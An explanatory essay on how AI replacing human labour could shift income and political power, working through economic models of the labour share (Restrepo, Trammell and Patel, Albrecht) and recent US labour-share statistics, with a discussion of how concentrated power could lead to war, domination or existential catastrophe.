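# How a shift of output from human labour to AI could change the balance of power and existential risk

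## The argument, step by step

Firms and governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that they once paid people to do. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far this will go, but many take seriously the possibility that AI will one day produce most of an economy's output. Some writers worry about what this would do to political power. People have had influence over states and employers partly because both needed their work, whether in factories, offices or armies. If AI does that work, the influence may pass to whoever owns or controls the AI. A shift of that size could end in war, in irreversible domination, or in people losing control of their own future.

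The reasoning runs through six steps:

1. AI comes to substitute for human work across most of the economy.
2. Income moves from workers to the owners of AI and of compute, meaning the processing capacity, in chips and data centres, that AI systems need for their training and use.
3. Governments, armies and firms need people less, so people lose leverage: the ability to make a ruler or employer give way by withholding something they need.
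4. A state's strength comes to depend less on its population and more on its AI and compute.
5. These shifts raise the chance of war, of permanent domination by one group or country, or of a loss of human control.
6. Nobody could reverse some of those outcomes.

The danger described in these steps would remain even if every AI system were perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its operators intended. The operators are a small part of humanity and have their own intentions, so a police force of obedient robots, for example, would do what the interior minister wants. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class concentrated power and mass unemployment as "systemic" risks, which arise from how AI fits into societies and can occur without any single system behaving badly. Misaligned AI, the subject of much of the writing on AI risk, would be a further danger.

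Each step can also fail separately, but the steps branch, so some routes through the argument don't need all six. For example, a war over AI supremacy could break out if AI substitutes for human work and national strength follows compute, even if no worker anywhere has lost leverage at home. That route needs only steps 1, 4, 5 and 6. If we invent an 80 per cent chance for each step, assuming the earlier ones held, the route has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), compared with 26 per cent for all six steps together (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A good objection to one of the middle steps therefore weakens the argument less than one might expect, while a good objection to the first would undermine nearly all of it.

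David Ricardo and Karl Marx wrote in the nineteenth century about machinery replacing workers. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* applies their ideas to present-day AI and takes from Marx the point that new machines disempower workers as well as deskilling them. The argument took its present form in several essays and papers published from the end of 2024. L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* was published on 28 December 2024 and later reworked for a series called *The Intelligence Curse*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the economically valuable mental work that people can do.) Jan Kulveit and colleagues followed with *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* appeared that March. By 2026 the idea had reached work on taxation, such as *Position* (2026), and on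 legal liability, such as *How to Count AIs* (2026).

### Workers, owners and the meaning of "capital"

People have long disagreed about whether AI will replace workers or only help them. Software that drafts a lawyer's letters makes the lawyer faster, while software that handles the client from the first call to the settlement makes the lawyer unnecessary. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect a transition like earlier ones, such as the Industrial Revolution, while many AI researchers think that AGI could replace human labour quickly, especially in combination with robots. Earlier transitions are strong evidence about machines that take over some tasks and leave others to people. They are much weaker evidence about machines that could also do whatever new tasks the economy creates, which are the machines that the first step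 of the argument is about.

AI is itself capital, which in economics means everything productive other than human labour: machines, buildings, chips, and the AI systems that run on them. It is therefore a mistake to describe AI as producing things "instead of labour or capital", as people sometimes do. L Rudolf L had to add a note to the 2024 essay because many readers had taken "capital" to mean just money, when L Rudolf L meant factories and data centres too. In the argument, one kind of capital displaces both workers and some older kinds of capital. If an insurer replaces its claims department with AI, the clerks lose their wages, but the landlord who let the office also loses rent, and the firm that sold the clerks their software may lose business. Owning capital therefore doesn't guarantee a gain. The companies that develop AI might not keep the gains either, because competition could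 pass them on to chip makers, electricity suppliers or the firms that use AI. *How to Count AIs* says that where the gains go is a hard question, and that it depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to prices (their elasticities).

The usual measure for the second step is the labour share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, as wages and benefits. If a bakery has $1,000 a day left after paying for flour and electricity, and $600 goes to the bakers and $400 to the owner and the bank, the labour share is 60 per cent. If the owner then buys an oven that one baker can run alone, and pays that baker $200 of the $1,000, the labour share falls to 20 per cent, although the remaining baker may be earning more than before. The second step is about the fall in the share, which can happen even when wages rise.

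For the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share of the nonfarm business sector at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3 per cent did not necessarily all go to owners. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York (2026) used the national accounts for the previous quarter to trace where each dollar of the whole country's income went. Workers received 50.4 cents. Profits after tax, interest and rents came to nearly 17 cents, and the income of proprietors and partners, which mixes pay for work with return on investment, came to 6.7 cents. Almost all the rest was taxes and depreciation (the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment). With depreciation and taxes removed, workers' pay made up 68.3 per cent of what was left, about the same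 as in the late 1940s but below the roughly 75 per cent of the 1970s. The record low is real, but it is specific to one way of measuring the labour share. That measure also does not show how pay is divided among workers, since it counts the pay of both chief executives and cashiers as labour income (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Estimating the US labor share*).

In any case, a drift of a few percentage points is tiny compared with the change the argument is about. In Restrepo's (2025) theoretical model, where compute can do all economically valuable work, the labour share tends towards zero as compute grows. Wages in the model settle at the value of the compute needed to reproduce a person's work, while the rest of the economy keeps growing. Labour could still keep a large share of income, even if machines made everything else, because people may go on wanting some things to be provided by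 a human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers the extreme case, a world where everyone who works does something like playing music or sport and people spend nearly all their income on it.

### Being poor and being ignored

The third step, a change in who can be safely ignored, is easy to confuse with the second, a change in who is rich. Taxes and transfers can correct a change in income, but they don't restore lost leverage, because the recipients depend on the payer's goodwill. Suppose that AI does all the work, and the government taxes the AI's owners and pays every citizen a generous monthly sum. Nobody is poor, but nobody can strike either, so if the government halves the payment the next year, citizens have nothing to withhold in response. Coal miners in a country that heats its homes with coal may be badly paid, but by striking they can force the government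 to negotiate within weeks.

*Position* argues that governments respond to citizens because citizens are the main source of economic growth, and that they would respond far less once AI had taken over that role. L Rudolf L's essay makes a similar point about the incentives of society at large. Incentives are only part of what moves a government, however. *How to Count AIs* objects that people will still be able to vote, choose their representatives and regulate AI. This is a serious objection, since people keep the vote when they stop working, as pensioners do. But a vote counts only if officials tally it honestly and soldiers won't help a loser stay in office, and so far those officials and soldiers have been people who could refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, observe that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters, any of whom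 may desert, and that a ruler with automated soldiers, police and administrators would not need one. The central question is whether votes would still constrain a government that no longer needed people's work.

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the ability to get people to do what they would not have done otherwise, and distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political sources of it. Ideological power draws on people's need for meaning and shared norms. Economic power comes from organising the production and exchange of what people live on, military power from organised force, and political power from the state's authority over a territory. The four overlap, but each is partly independent, and Mann thinks no single one can determine the shape of a society.

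Under Mann's scheme, the third step requires more than it first seems to. In his account, ordinary people became a political force in the early twentieth century because they were gathered in cities and factories, served as conscripts in mass armies and joined mass parties, all in the same period. If AI replaced people only as workers, rulers would still need them as soldiers and ideological supporters. People would lose their leverage more generally only if AI replaced them, or at least made them dispensable, in most of these roles at once.

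### Power at home and power abroad

The fourth step concerns the balance of power, the division of economic and military strength between states. An advanced country of 100 million people can normally produce about ten times as much, and recruit about ten times as many soldiers, as an equally advanced country of 10 million. If data centres do the work and drones do the fighting, relative strength depends instead on chips and power stations, which the small country may be able to buy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state's influence rested in the past on wealth and population, but that with enough capable AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, a state could turn capital into the equivalent of a skilled workforce. Its power would then depend on how good its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on.

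This is different from a government's power over its own people, although the same technology lies behind both. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on Mann's work, Schroeder notes that Mann likewise distinguishes political power within a state from political power between states. The two can move in opposite directions. If every state obtained the same amount of AI per head, the balance of power might hardly change, yet each government could stop needing its citizens. If one democracy pulled far ahead of the world while keeping power well spread at home, its own voters would be secure, but everyone else would be subject to their decisions. A policy that fixes one of these problems may do nothing for the other. For example, sharing AI widely among governments makes states more equal in strength but gives their citizens no more leverage.

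### From a shift in power to a catastrophe

The first four steps describe a redistribution of power, which some people would dislike and others welcome. The fifth step describes three ways it could become dangerous. The first is war. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the idea of "Thucydides' Trap", in which a leading power that sees a rival about to overtake it may choose to fight while it is still ahead. They add that the rival could face the same pressure if the leader were about to gain a permanent lead. The second is domination, either by a ruler whose automated forces never mutiny or by a state that no other can resist. The third is a loss of human control in which no one seizes power. People and institutions hand one function after another to AI because it does the job better, until human decisions no longer control what happens.

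Concentrated power does not lead to any of these by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from it must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. This is a fair demand, because many countries have had very unequal wealth and kept their elections, and others, such as Spain and Portugal, lost democracy for decades and recovered it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours regards extreme power concentration as a pressing problem, but its profile *Extreme power concentration* lists counterarguments, including that power might stay distributed by default and that the future might be all right even if it did not.

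The last step concerns permanence, which distinguishes an existential catastrophe from other disasters. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie make the same distinction. They class the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as catastrophic rather than existential because Europe recovered. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would count as existential even if it killed far fewer people.

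Past regimes ended in part because rulers died and supporters changed their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest how AI might weaken the second of these causes. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded. If it governed the whole world, it would also have no foreign rival to bring it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse also raise a difficulty about the word "permanent". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. If a revolution could in principle topple a world regime but almost certainly never would, that potential would in a sense survive, although most of the future's expected value would be lost. For the sixth step, it is more sensible to require that the regime's end be very improbable than that it be impossible, since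 hardly anyone could prove that a political order will never end. This is still a severe test, because the regime would have to withstand every cause of collapse, including those nobody has yet thought of, for as long as people existed.

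## Models of an economy in which AI can do all the work

The second step of the argument is that income moves from workers to the owners of AI once AI can substitute for most human work. Whether this happens depends largely on how well machines can substitute for people. Economists have a standard formula for calculating the consequences, which is simple enough to try with small numbers.

### A worked example

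A production function gives the output of an economy, Y, from its capital, K, and its labour, L. One common form is:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the work capital does, and r reflects how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually restate r as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2 per cent more machines per worker.

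In a competitive economy a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That is the derivative of Y with respect to L, or (1 − a)L^(r − 1)Y^(1 − r). Multiplying this wage by L gives total wages, and dividing total wages by Y gives the labour share:

labour share = (1 − a)L^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose that a is 0.4 and that K and L are both 1. Output is then 1, and labour gets 60 per cent of it. Now let capital grow a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same size. The result depends on the elasticity:

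| Case | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth in capital | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 1.66 | 99% | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 6.31 | 60% | 3.79 | 2.52 |
| After, elasticity 2 | 21.2 | 13% | 2.76 | 18.4 |
| After, perfect substitutes | 40.6 | 1.5% | 0.60 | 40.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so K^r is 0.01 and the labour share is 0.6/(0.004 + 0.6), or about 99 per cent. The owners have a hundred times as many machines as before but earn about 3 per cent of what they used to, because there are too few people to operate the machines. Capital and labour are gross complements here, meaning that more of one raises the other's share of income. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, K^r is 10 and the labour share is 0.6/(4 + 0.6), or about 13 per cent. They are now gross substitutes, so more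 capital lowers labour's share. Total wages still rise 4.6-fold, from 0.6 to 2.76, because the economy is 21 times as large.

A lower labour share does not have to mean lower wages, as with the bakery's new oven. In this formula, extra capital never lowers wages. For wages to fall, something else has to be scarce. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) treats AI and ordinary physical capital as separate inputs, so people and AI compete for the same buildings and equipment. More AI then lowers the labour share if the elasticity between AI and people is above 1, but it lowers wages only if that elasticity is above about 3.

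Real wages and labour's share of output have moved in opposite directions before. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) fit the same formula to American data and estimate that the falling labour share contributed about 16 per cent of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019, because output rose by more than enough to make up for workers' smaller share. Their result assumes competitive markets, and workers lose if their share falls because employers have gained market power.

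The example also shows how much leverage workers would have in a general strike, when L is zero. With an elasticity of 0.5, output falls to zero, however many machines there are. With an elasticity of 2, the strike cuts output by 84 per cent before the growth in capital and by 24 per cent after it. After that growth, workers earn 4.6 times as much but have lost most of their power to halt the economy.

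### Restrepo's model

The last row of the table assumes perfect substitution from the outset. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar result from weaker assumptions. It models an economy with many types of work, each of which people or compute can do. The amount of compute needed to replace a person varies, but Restrepo assumes that it is finite for every type of work and that the total stock of compute grows without limit. Restrepo also supposes that computers can control whatever machinery they need, so the first assumption covers physical work too. It therefore amounts to full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs.

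Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work that a growing economy needs more and more of, and its price rises without limit if the supply doesn't keep up. Likely examples are growing food, producing energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is work that people would value but that the economy can keep growing without, such as hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

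In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well. This seems to contradict comparative advantage, by which people should specialise in whatever they are relatively best at, even if AI is better at everything. But suppose AI did everything except farming. As compute grew, the economy would produce more and more of every other good, while the number of farmers kept the food supply fixed. Food would become so expensive that firms would divert some compute to farming. The same would happen with any bottleneck, so only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

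From then on, human work adds to what compute produces. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output is proportional to the economy's compute plus the compute that would be needed to replace all its workers. Suppose that one unit of compute produces $5 of output an hour and that it takes four units to replace a worker. Employers will not pay a worker more than $20 an hour, and competition between them means that no worker needs to accept less. If there are 100 workers and 400 units of compute, output is $4,000 an hour and the labour share is 50 per cent. If compute grows to 39,600 units, the wage is still $20 an hour, but output is $200,000 an hour and the labour share is 1 per cent.

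This limit also applies to supplementary work. If bartenders earned more than it would cost to replace them with compute, bar owners would replace them. People keep working as bartenders only where the job pays less than that, so their wages cannot grow as fast as the economy either.

Restrepo illustrates the possible scale with estimates of computing power. A human brain may perform between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, all the world's computers together about 10²¹, and the computers of the distant future perhaps 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would have a negligible fraction of that future computing power. By the same estimates, though, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and their combined power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match that of all human brains. The comparison is rough, since an AI system may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain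 to do the same job.

Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as they were before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. A competitive economy puts everyone to their most valuable use, so they must be earning at least that much outside the zone. The argument covers only the sum of wages, so particular workers can still lose badly, and it fails if the AI economy would outbid the zone for land or energy it needs. Restrepo thinks AI would partly relieve such shortages by expanding the supply of both.

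During the transition to full automation, wages depend on how much compute is available and how suddenly AI gains new abilities. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise, though particular skills lose value for a time. If compute is plentiful and new abilities arrive suddenly, wages rise and fall abruptly. For example, a surgeon might earn $300 an hour because no machine can perform surgery. On the day a machine can do all of the surgeon's work for $20 an hour, the surgeon's wage drops to $20.

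Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the scientific research. The economy then grows faster than the supply of compute, because better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, but growth doesn't explode unless the supply of compute does.

The paper's title comes from a comparison that bears on workers' leverage. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the model hardly anyone would notice. In the example above, a strike by all 100 workers would halve output at the start, but the same strike later on would reduce it by 1 per cent.

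### The reply to Restrepo

In a published comment, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of Restrepo's assumptions, including that AI could do every kind of work. They doubt that it could replace athletes, since human effort is part of what spectators pay to see. But they also show that this may not matter much for Restrepo's conclusion about growth. If spectators would accept other entertainment at some price, the economy can grow without limit even if AI does only part of the work.

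A more damaging objection is to Restrepo's assumption about returns to scale, that doubling labour and compute doubles output. If production also needs rare earth minerals, a shortage of them could hold back growth however clever the machines are. The assumption also covers what people want, but as people get richer they tend to spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. Either problem could keep the economy from ever reaching the state Restrepo describes.

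Thompson and colleagues are also less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. A worker who benefits from partial automation could lose from full automation, particularly if machines take over the most expert parts of the job. Thompson and colleagues add that the owners of AI companies might become politically powerful enough to stop paying workers what they contribute. The wage floor in the model, which depends on competition between employers, would then no longer protect anyone.

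Their last objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute for granted. They note that the performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite a study of computer vision, which found that human workers would stay cheaper for decades at many tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are reasons to expect a slower transition, but slower progress in chips need not mean slower progress in AI. By Thompson and colleagues' own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

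### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

Restrepo's labour share doesn't measure how income is divided among the owners. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that this division would become extremely unequal. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations unless wars, wasteful heirs or redistribution break it up. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn better returns, so their capital grows faster.

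In their view, Piketty was wrong about the past because the process used to correct itself. As the rich accumulated capital, each unit of it became less useful and labour became more valuable, as in the table's row for an elasticity of 0.5. They compare capital owners to people who own every oasis in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

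They offer several kinds of evidence that capital and labour have been complements. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent even though capital has multiplied. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller capital share. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. Growth in the leading economies has been fairly steady for centuries. If capital could have expanded without needing more workers, technical progress should have made growth accelerate. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports low substitutability between capital and labour, at least for the United States.

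This is strong evidence about the past, though the self-correction may have been weaker than the oasis example suggests. Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrial countries combined, though the second figure is much less certain. At 0.92, a hundredfold increase in capital in the worked example would raise the labour share only from 60 to 69 per cent.

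Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because people would no longer have to operate them. Their owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent, and income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Even 0.75 may understate inequality in an automated economy, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a modest house contributes nothing to such an economy. Company shares are more relevant, and their Gini coefficient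 is probably well above 0.9, since the richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent.

Inequality could then keep growing. If two families start out equally rich and their fortunes grow by 4 and 6 per cent a year, the second will be nearly seven times as rich as the first after a century. At present, a family that loses its fortune can earn another, since its children can work or start a business. In an automated economy, wages would be tiny compared with income from capital, and AI systems would start the businesses. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose their chance of catching up for much the same reason, and they want governments to tax capital heavily.

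### Tasks that only people can do

All of this requires that machines eventually become able to do every essential task. Some economists expect that some of these tasks will remain beyond machines, and call them "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth stays moderate in the model because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1 and productivity in the human tasks grows slowly. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), calibrated models of AI-driven growth put this elasticity at 0.5 to 0.67. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last weak link will be people's checking of AI's work, and that even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, the remaining 1 per cent would limit total output.

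The worked example supports this objection only up to a point. Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.5 and capital at 100, while a, which Autor and Kausik interpret as capital's share of tasks, rises from 0.4 towards 1. When a reaches 0.99, the labour share is about 50 per cent and total wages are 25, roughly forty times their original level. At 0.999 the labour share is 9 per cent and wages are about 8. At 0.99999 wages are 0.1, a sixth of their original level. Workers can earn very high wages as a bottleneck until almost all tasks are automated, so good wages in a highly automated economy would be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

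*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) proves that labour income need not vanish on the way to full automation if capital accumulates fast enough, or if technology makes the remaining workers productive enough. Wages in Restrepo's model also have a floor, unlike in this formula, because people can keep doing the same jobs as AI.

The weak-link economists' argument therefore works only if machines remain unable to do some essential task at an affordable price. Verification doesn't seem likely to remain such a task, since every employer that pays people to check AI's work has a reason to automate the checking.

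Even a lasting bottleneck might help few people. If a few thousand expert inspectors were indispensable, their pay could keep the labour share high while everyone else's stayed low.

### Demand for human company

Some work might stay human because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts the growth of a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on who provides them. Workers would move into it much as 40 per cent of the American workforce once moved from farms to factories and offices.

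In a later essay for Forethought, Trammell shows that a mild taste for human service could be enough to make people spend most of their income on it. Suppose that people can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and up to 1 unit from human services, and that each additional amount of either adds less satisfaction than the last. If there is as much of the machine-made goods as of human services, people spend about 9 per cent of their income on human services. That share rises to 52 per cent with five times as much of the machine-made goods, and to 99 per cent with ten times as much, because people then have little use for more of these goods and their price collapses.

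Trammell still thinks that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. One reason is that enjoying human performances takes time. If machines offered something far more enjoyable for the same evening, many people would skip a concert even if it were free. Another reason is that some wants have no obvious limit. Armies compete with other armies, so governments may go on buying robots long after consumers have enough. Arts, entertainment and recreation are also a small sector to begin with. They make up 1.1 per cent of American spending, and their wages make up less than 0.6 per cent of the economy.

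Concentrated ownership makes a high labour share harder to sustain. If a few thousand families own nearly everything, the labour share stays high only if they spend most of their income on other people's company, which is difficult because they have no more hours in the day than anyone else. Imas's argument requires human service to remain attractive to whoever has the money, whereas Trammell and Patel's requires only one machine-made good that rich people or governments never tire of buying.

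### Whether capital would keep growing

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution of capital for labour could raise capital's share of income but disputes that the share would reach 100 per cent. That would require capital to keep growing forever. Investors add machines only while the return covers depreciation, including obsolescence, plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year they want as compensation for waiting. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value a year, which would require a return of at least 33 per cent.

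In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on an extra unit of capital is 0.16 + 0.24/√K. This return starts at 40 per cent and falls towards 16 per cent as capital grows. If investors require a return of 33 per cent, capital stops growing at about twice its original level, and labour keeps 52 per cent of income. If they require 20 per cent, capital stops growing at 36 times its original level, and labour keeps 20 per cent. If they require less than 16 per cent, capital never stops growing, and the labour share tends to zero.

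Trammell and Patel's argument therefore requires the return on capital to stay above what investors require at every level of capital, while Albrecht's requires it to fall below that at some level. Nobody knows which will happen. A chip loses value quickly when next year's chip does more work for the same money, but that improvement also makes new investment more attractive, so obsolescence is a weaker obstacle to capital growth than it looks. Albrecht acknowledges that progress has both effects and that the outcome depends on which is larger. A shortage of land or energy could also stop capital from growing, but their owners might then gain more than workers would.

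Albrecht describes perfect substitution as a second route to a zero labour share, in which labour becomes worthless regardless of how much capital there is. If this refers to the formula above, it is mistaken, because workers in the last row of the table still earn 0.6. Their share is tiny only because capital has grown a hundredfold.

Whether the labour share falls to zero or to 20 per cent matters less for the argument about power than for the theory, because either would be a drastic change from today.

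### Who can hold capital

If everyone owned the same amount of capital, a labour share of zero would make nobody poorer than anyone else. Trammell and Patel's conclusion about inequality therefore depends on people starting with different amounts of capital, and their prediction of ever-growing inequality depends on people differing in how well they can keep and increase it.

They clearly differ at present. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they have nothing to invest. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and the share of American corporate capital in such companies rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could narrow this gap by making it easier to value private companies or to pool small savings.

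Labour's share of income can fall towards zero even if most people never save. In *Growth, Automation and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) prove that this happens if robots can produce more robots, some households are patient enough to keep saving, and consumers do not keep shifting their spending as they get richer in ways that create jobs for displaced workers. The saving condition is easy to meet because a patient minority is enough. That minority would end up with most of the capital, while the majority would depend on wages that make up a shrinking share of total income.

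The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), objects that Trammell and Patel assume that the owners will be human, that people will understand their investments well enough to control them, and that governments will enforce property rights however large the fortunes become. If the law let AI systems own property, the systems that reinvested most effectively could grow richer than any human investor. Even without such a law, a person's claim to a robot factory has value only while courts and police will enforce it, and in a fully automated state AI would do much of the enforcing.

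## The United States in 2025 and 2026: which sectors and incomes are shifting

The economies in these models have far more AI than any country has today. The United States is a good place to look for early signs of the predicted changes because its companies have adopted AI quickly and its government publishes frequent figures on pay, output and employment. If the first two steps of the argument are under way there, employers should be producing more without hiring more people for work that AI does well, and workers' share of income should be falling. Both are happening, but how much AI has contributed is much less clear.

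### How the labour share fell to 52.7 per cent

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the labour share by dividing what workers in the nonfarm business sector earn, including employers' contributions to benefit plans, by the value of what the sector produces. The sector excludes farms, government, nonprofit organisations and households, which together make up about a quarter of gross domestic product. The labour share therefore covers a bank programmer's pay but not a state school teacher's. The sector produces roughly $25 trillion a year, so one percentage point of the labour share is worth about $250 billion.

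The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of the share about five weeks after a quarter ends and revises it later, sometimes by a lot. In January 2026 it put the share for the third quarter of 2025 at 53.8 per cent. Its first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was higher, at 54.1 per cent, but this was still the lowest on record, as Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported, because the Bureau had since raised its earlier figures. *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (Nordqvist, 2026) gave a first estimate of 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, and Popular Information (2026) reported later figures of 53.7 per cent for the first quarter and 52.8 per cent for the second. In September the government revised its national accounts back to 2021. The revised shares in the table are calculated from the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), assuming that the share for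 the third quarter of 2026 is 53.0 per cent, as the Bureau first published.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7%, then 54.0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8%, then 53.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 52.7% |

The share fell by about 1.2 percentage points in a year, and a single revision changed the second-quarter figure by half that amount. It is fairly certain that the share fell, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of any real change.

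The Bureau's other figures help to explain the fall in the labour share. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2 per cent and output per hour by 2.4 per cent, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by 1.8 per cent. For the labour share to fall as it did, the price of each unit must have risen by about 4 per cent. Average hourly pay still rose by 0.7 per cent after inflation.

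A broader measure gives a similar result. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, which would make 2026 the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half.

### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the fall

The decline in the labour share began long before generative AI. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. It fell ten points between the start of 2000, when it was 63.9 per cent, and the third quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 points a year. The latest year's fall was three times that average, but the decline has always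 been uneven.

Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks that most of the productivity gains behind the falling share predate the AI boom (Roytburg 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending, and to cautious hiring by companies that had taken on too many people during the recovery from the pandemic. But he doesn't find the trend reassuring, and sees no reason why the share should stop falling at 50 per cent.

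Indeed Hiring Lab's figures partly support Daco. Total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by extra work or equipment, grew by 1.5 per cent in 2024 but only 0.8 per cent in 2025. Companies produced more per hour in 2025 largely because they had bought more equipment and software. Some of those purchases were AI, so AI may still have contributed to the growth, even though the figures are evidence against a leap in efficiency.

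Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, raises a different objection in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor’s Share of Income* (2026). The price of a product includes taxes such as import duties, which go to the government and not to workers or owners. The Bureau counts these taxes as part of output, so a tariff can lower the labour share even if workers and owners divide the rest as before. Suppose a shop has $100 left after paying its suppliers, of which $55 goes to the staff, $40 to the owner and $5 to the government in such taxes. If the tax rises to $8 and customers pay the difference, the labour share drops from 55 to 53.4 per cent, though the staff and the owner still receive the same amounts.

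With these taxes removed, Prakken finds that the labour share fell from 69 per cent in 2000 to 61 per cent in 2022, but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026. Prakken agrees that AI agents should lower the labour share, and regards such a fall as the surest sign that firms have adopted them.

Prakken's series ends just before the two quarters in which the official share fell fastest, and taxes seem unlikely to explain that drop. Taxes would have had to rise by about 2.5 per cent of the sector's output, or some $600 billion a year, within six months to lower the share from 54.0 to 52.7 per cent on their own. Corporate profits also rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter, according to Popular Information, which a tax increase would not cause. Owners probably gained at workers' expense in the middle of 2026, but two quarters are too few to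 tell whether AI was responsible.

### Where the gains have gone

Corporate earnings reached an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). They had grown by 23 per cent over the year while GDP grew by 6 per cent, so their share of GDP must have risen from about 11.5 to 13.4 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that profit per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7 per cent over the year, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 per cent.

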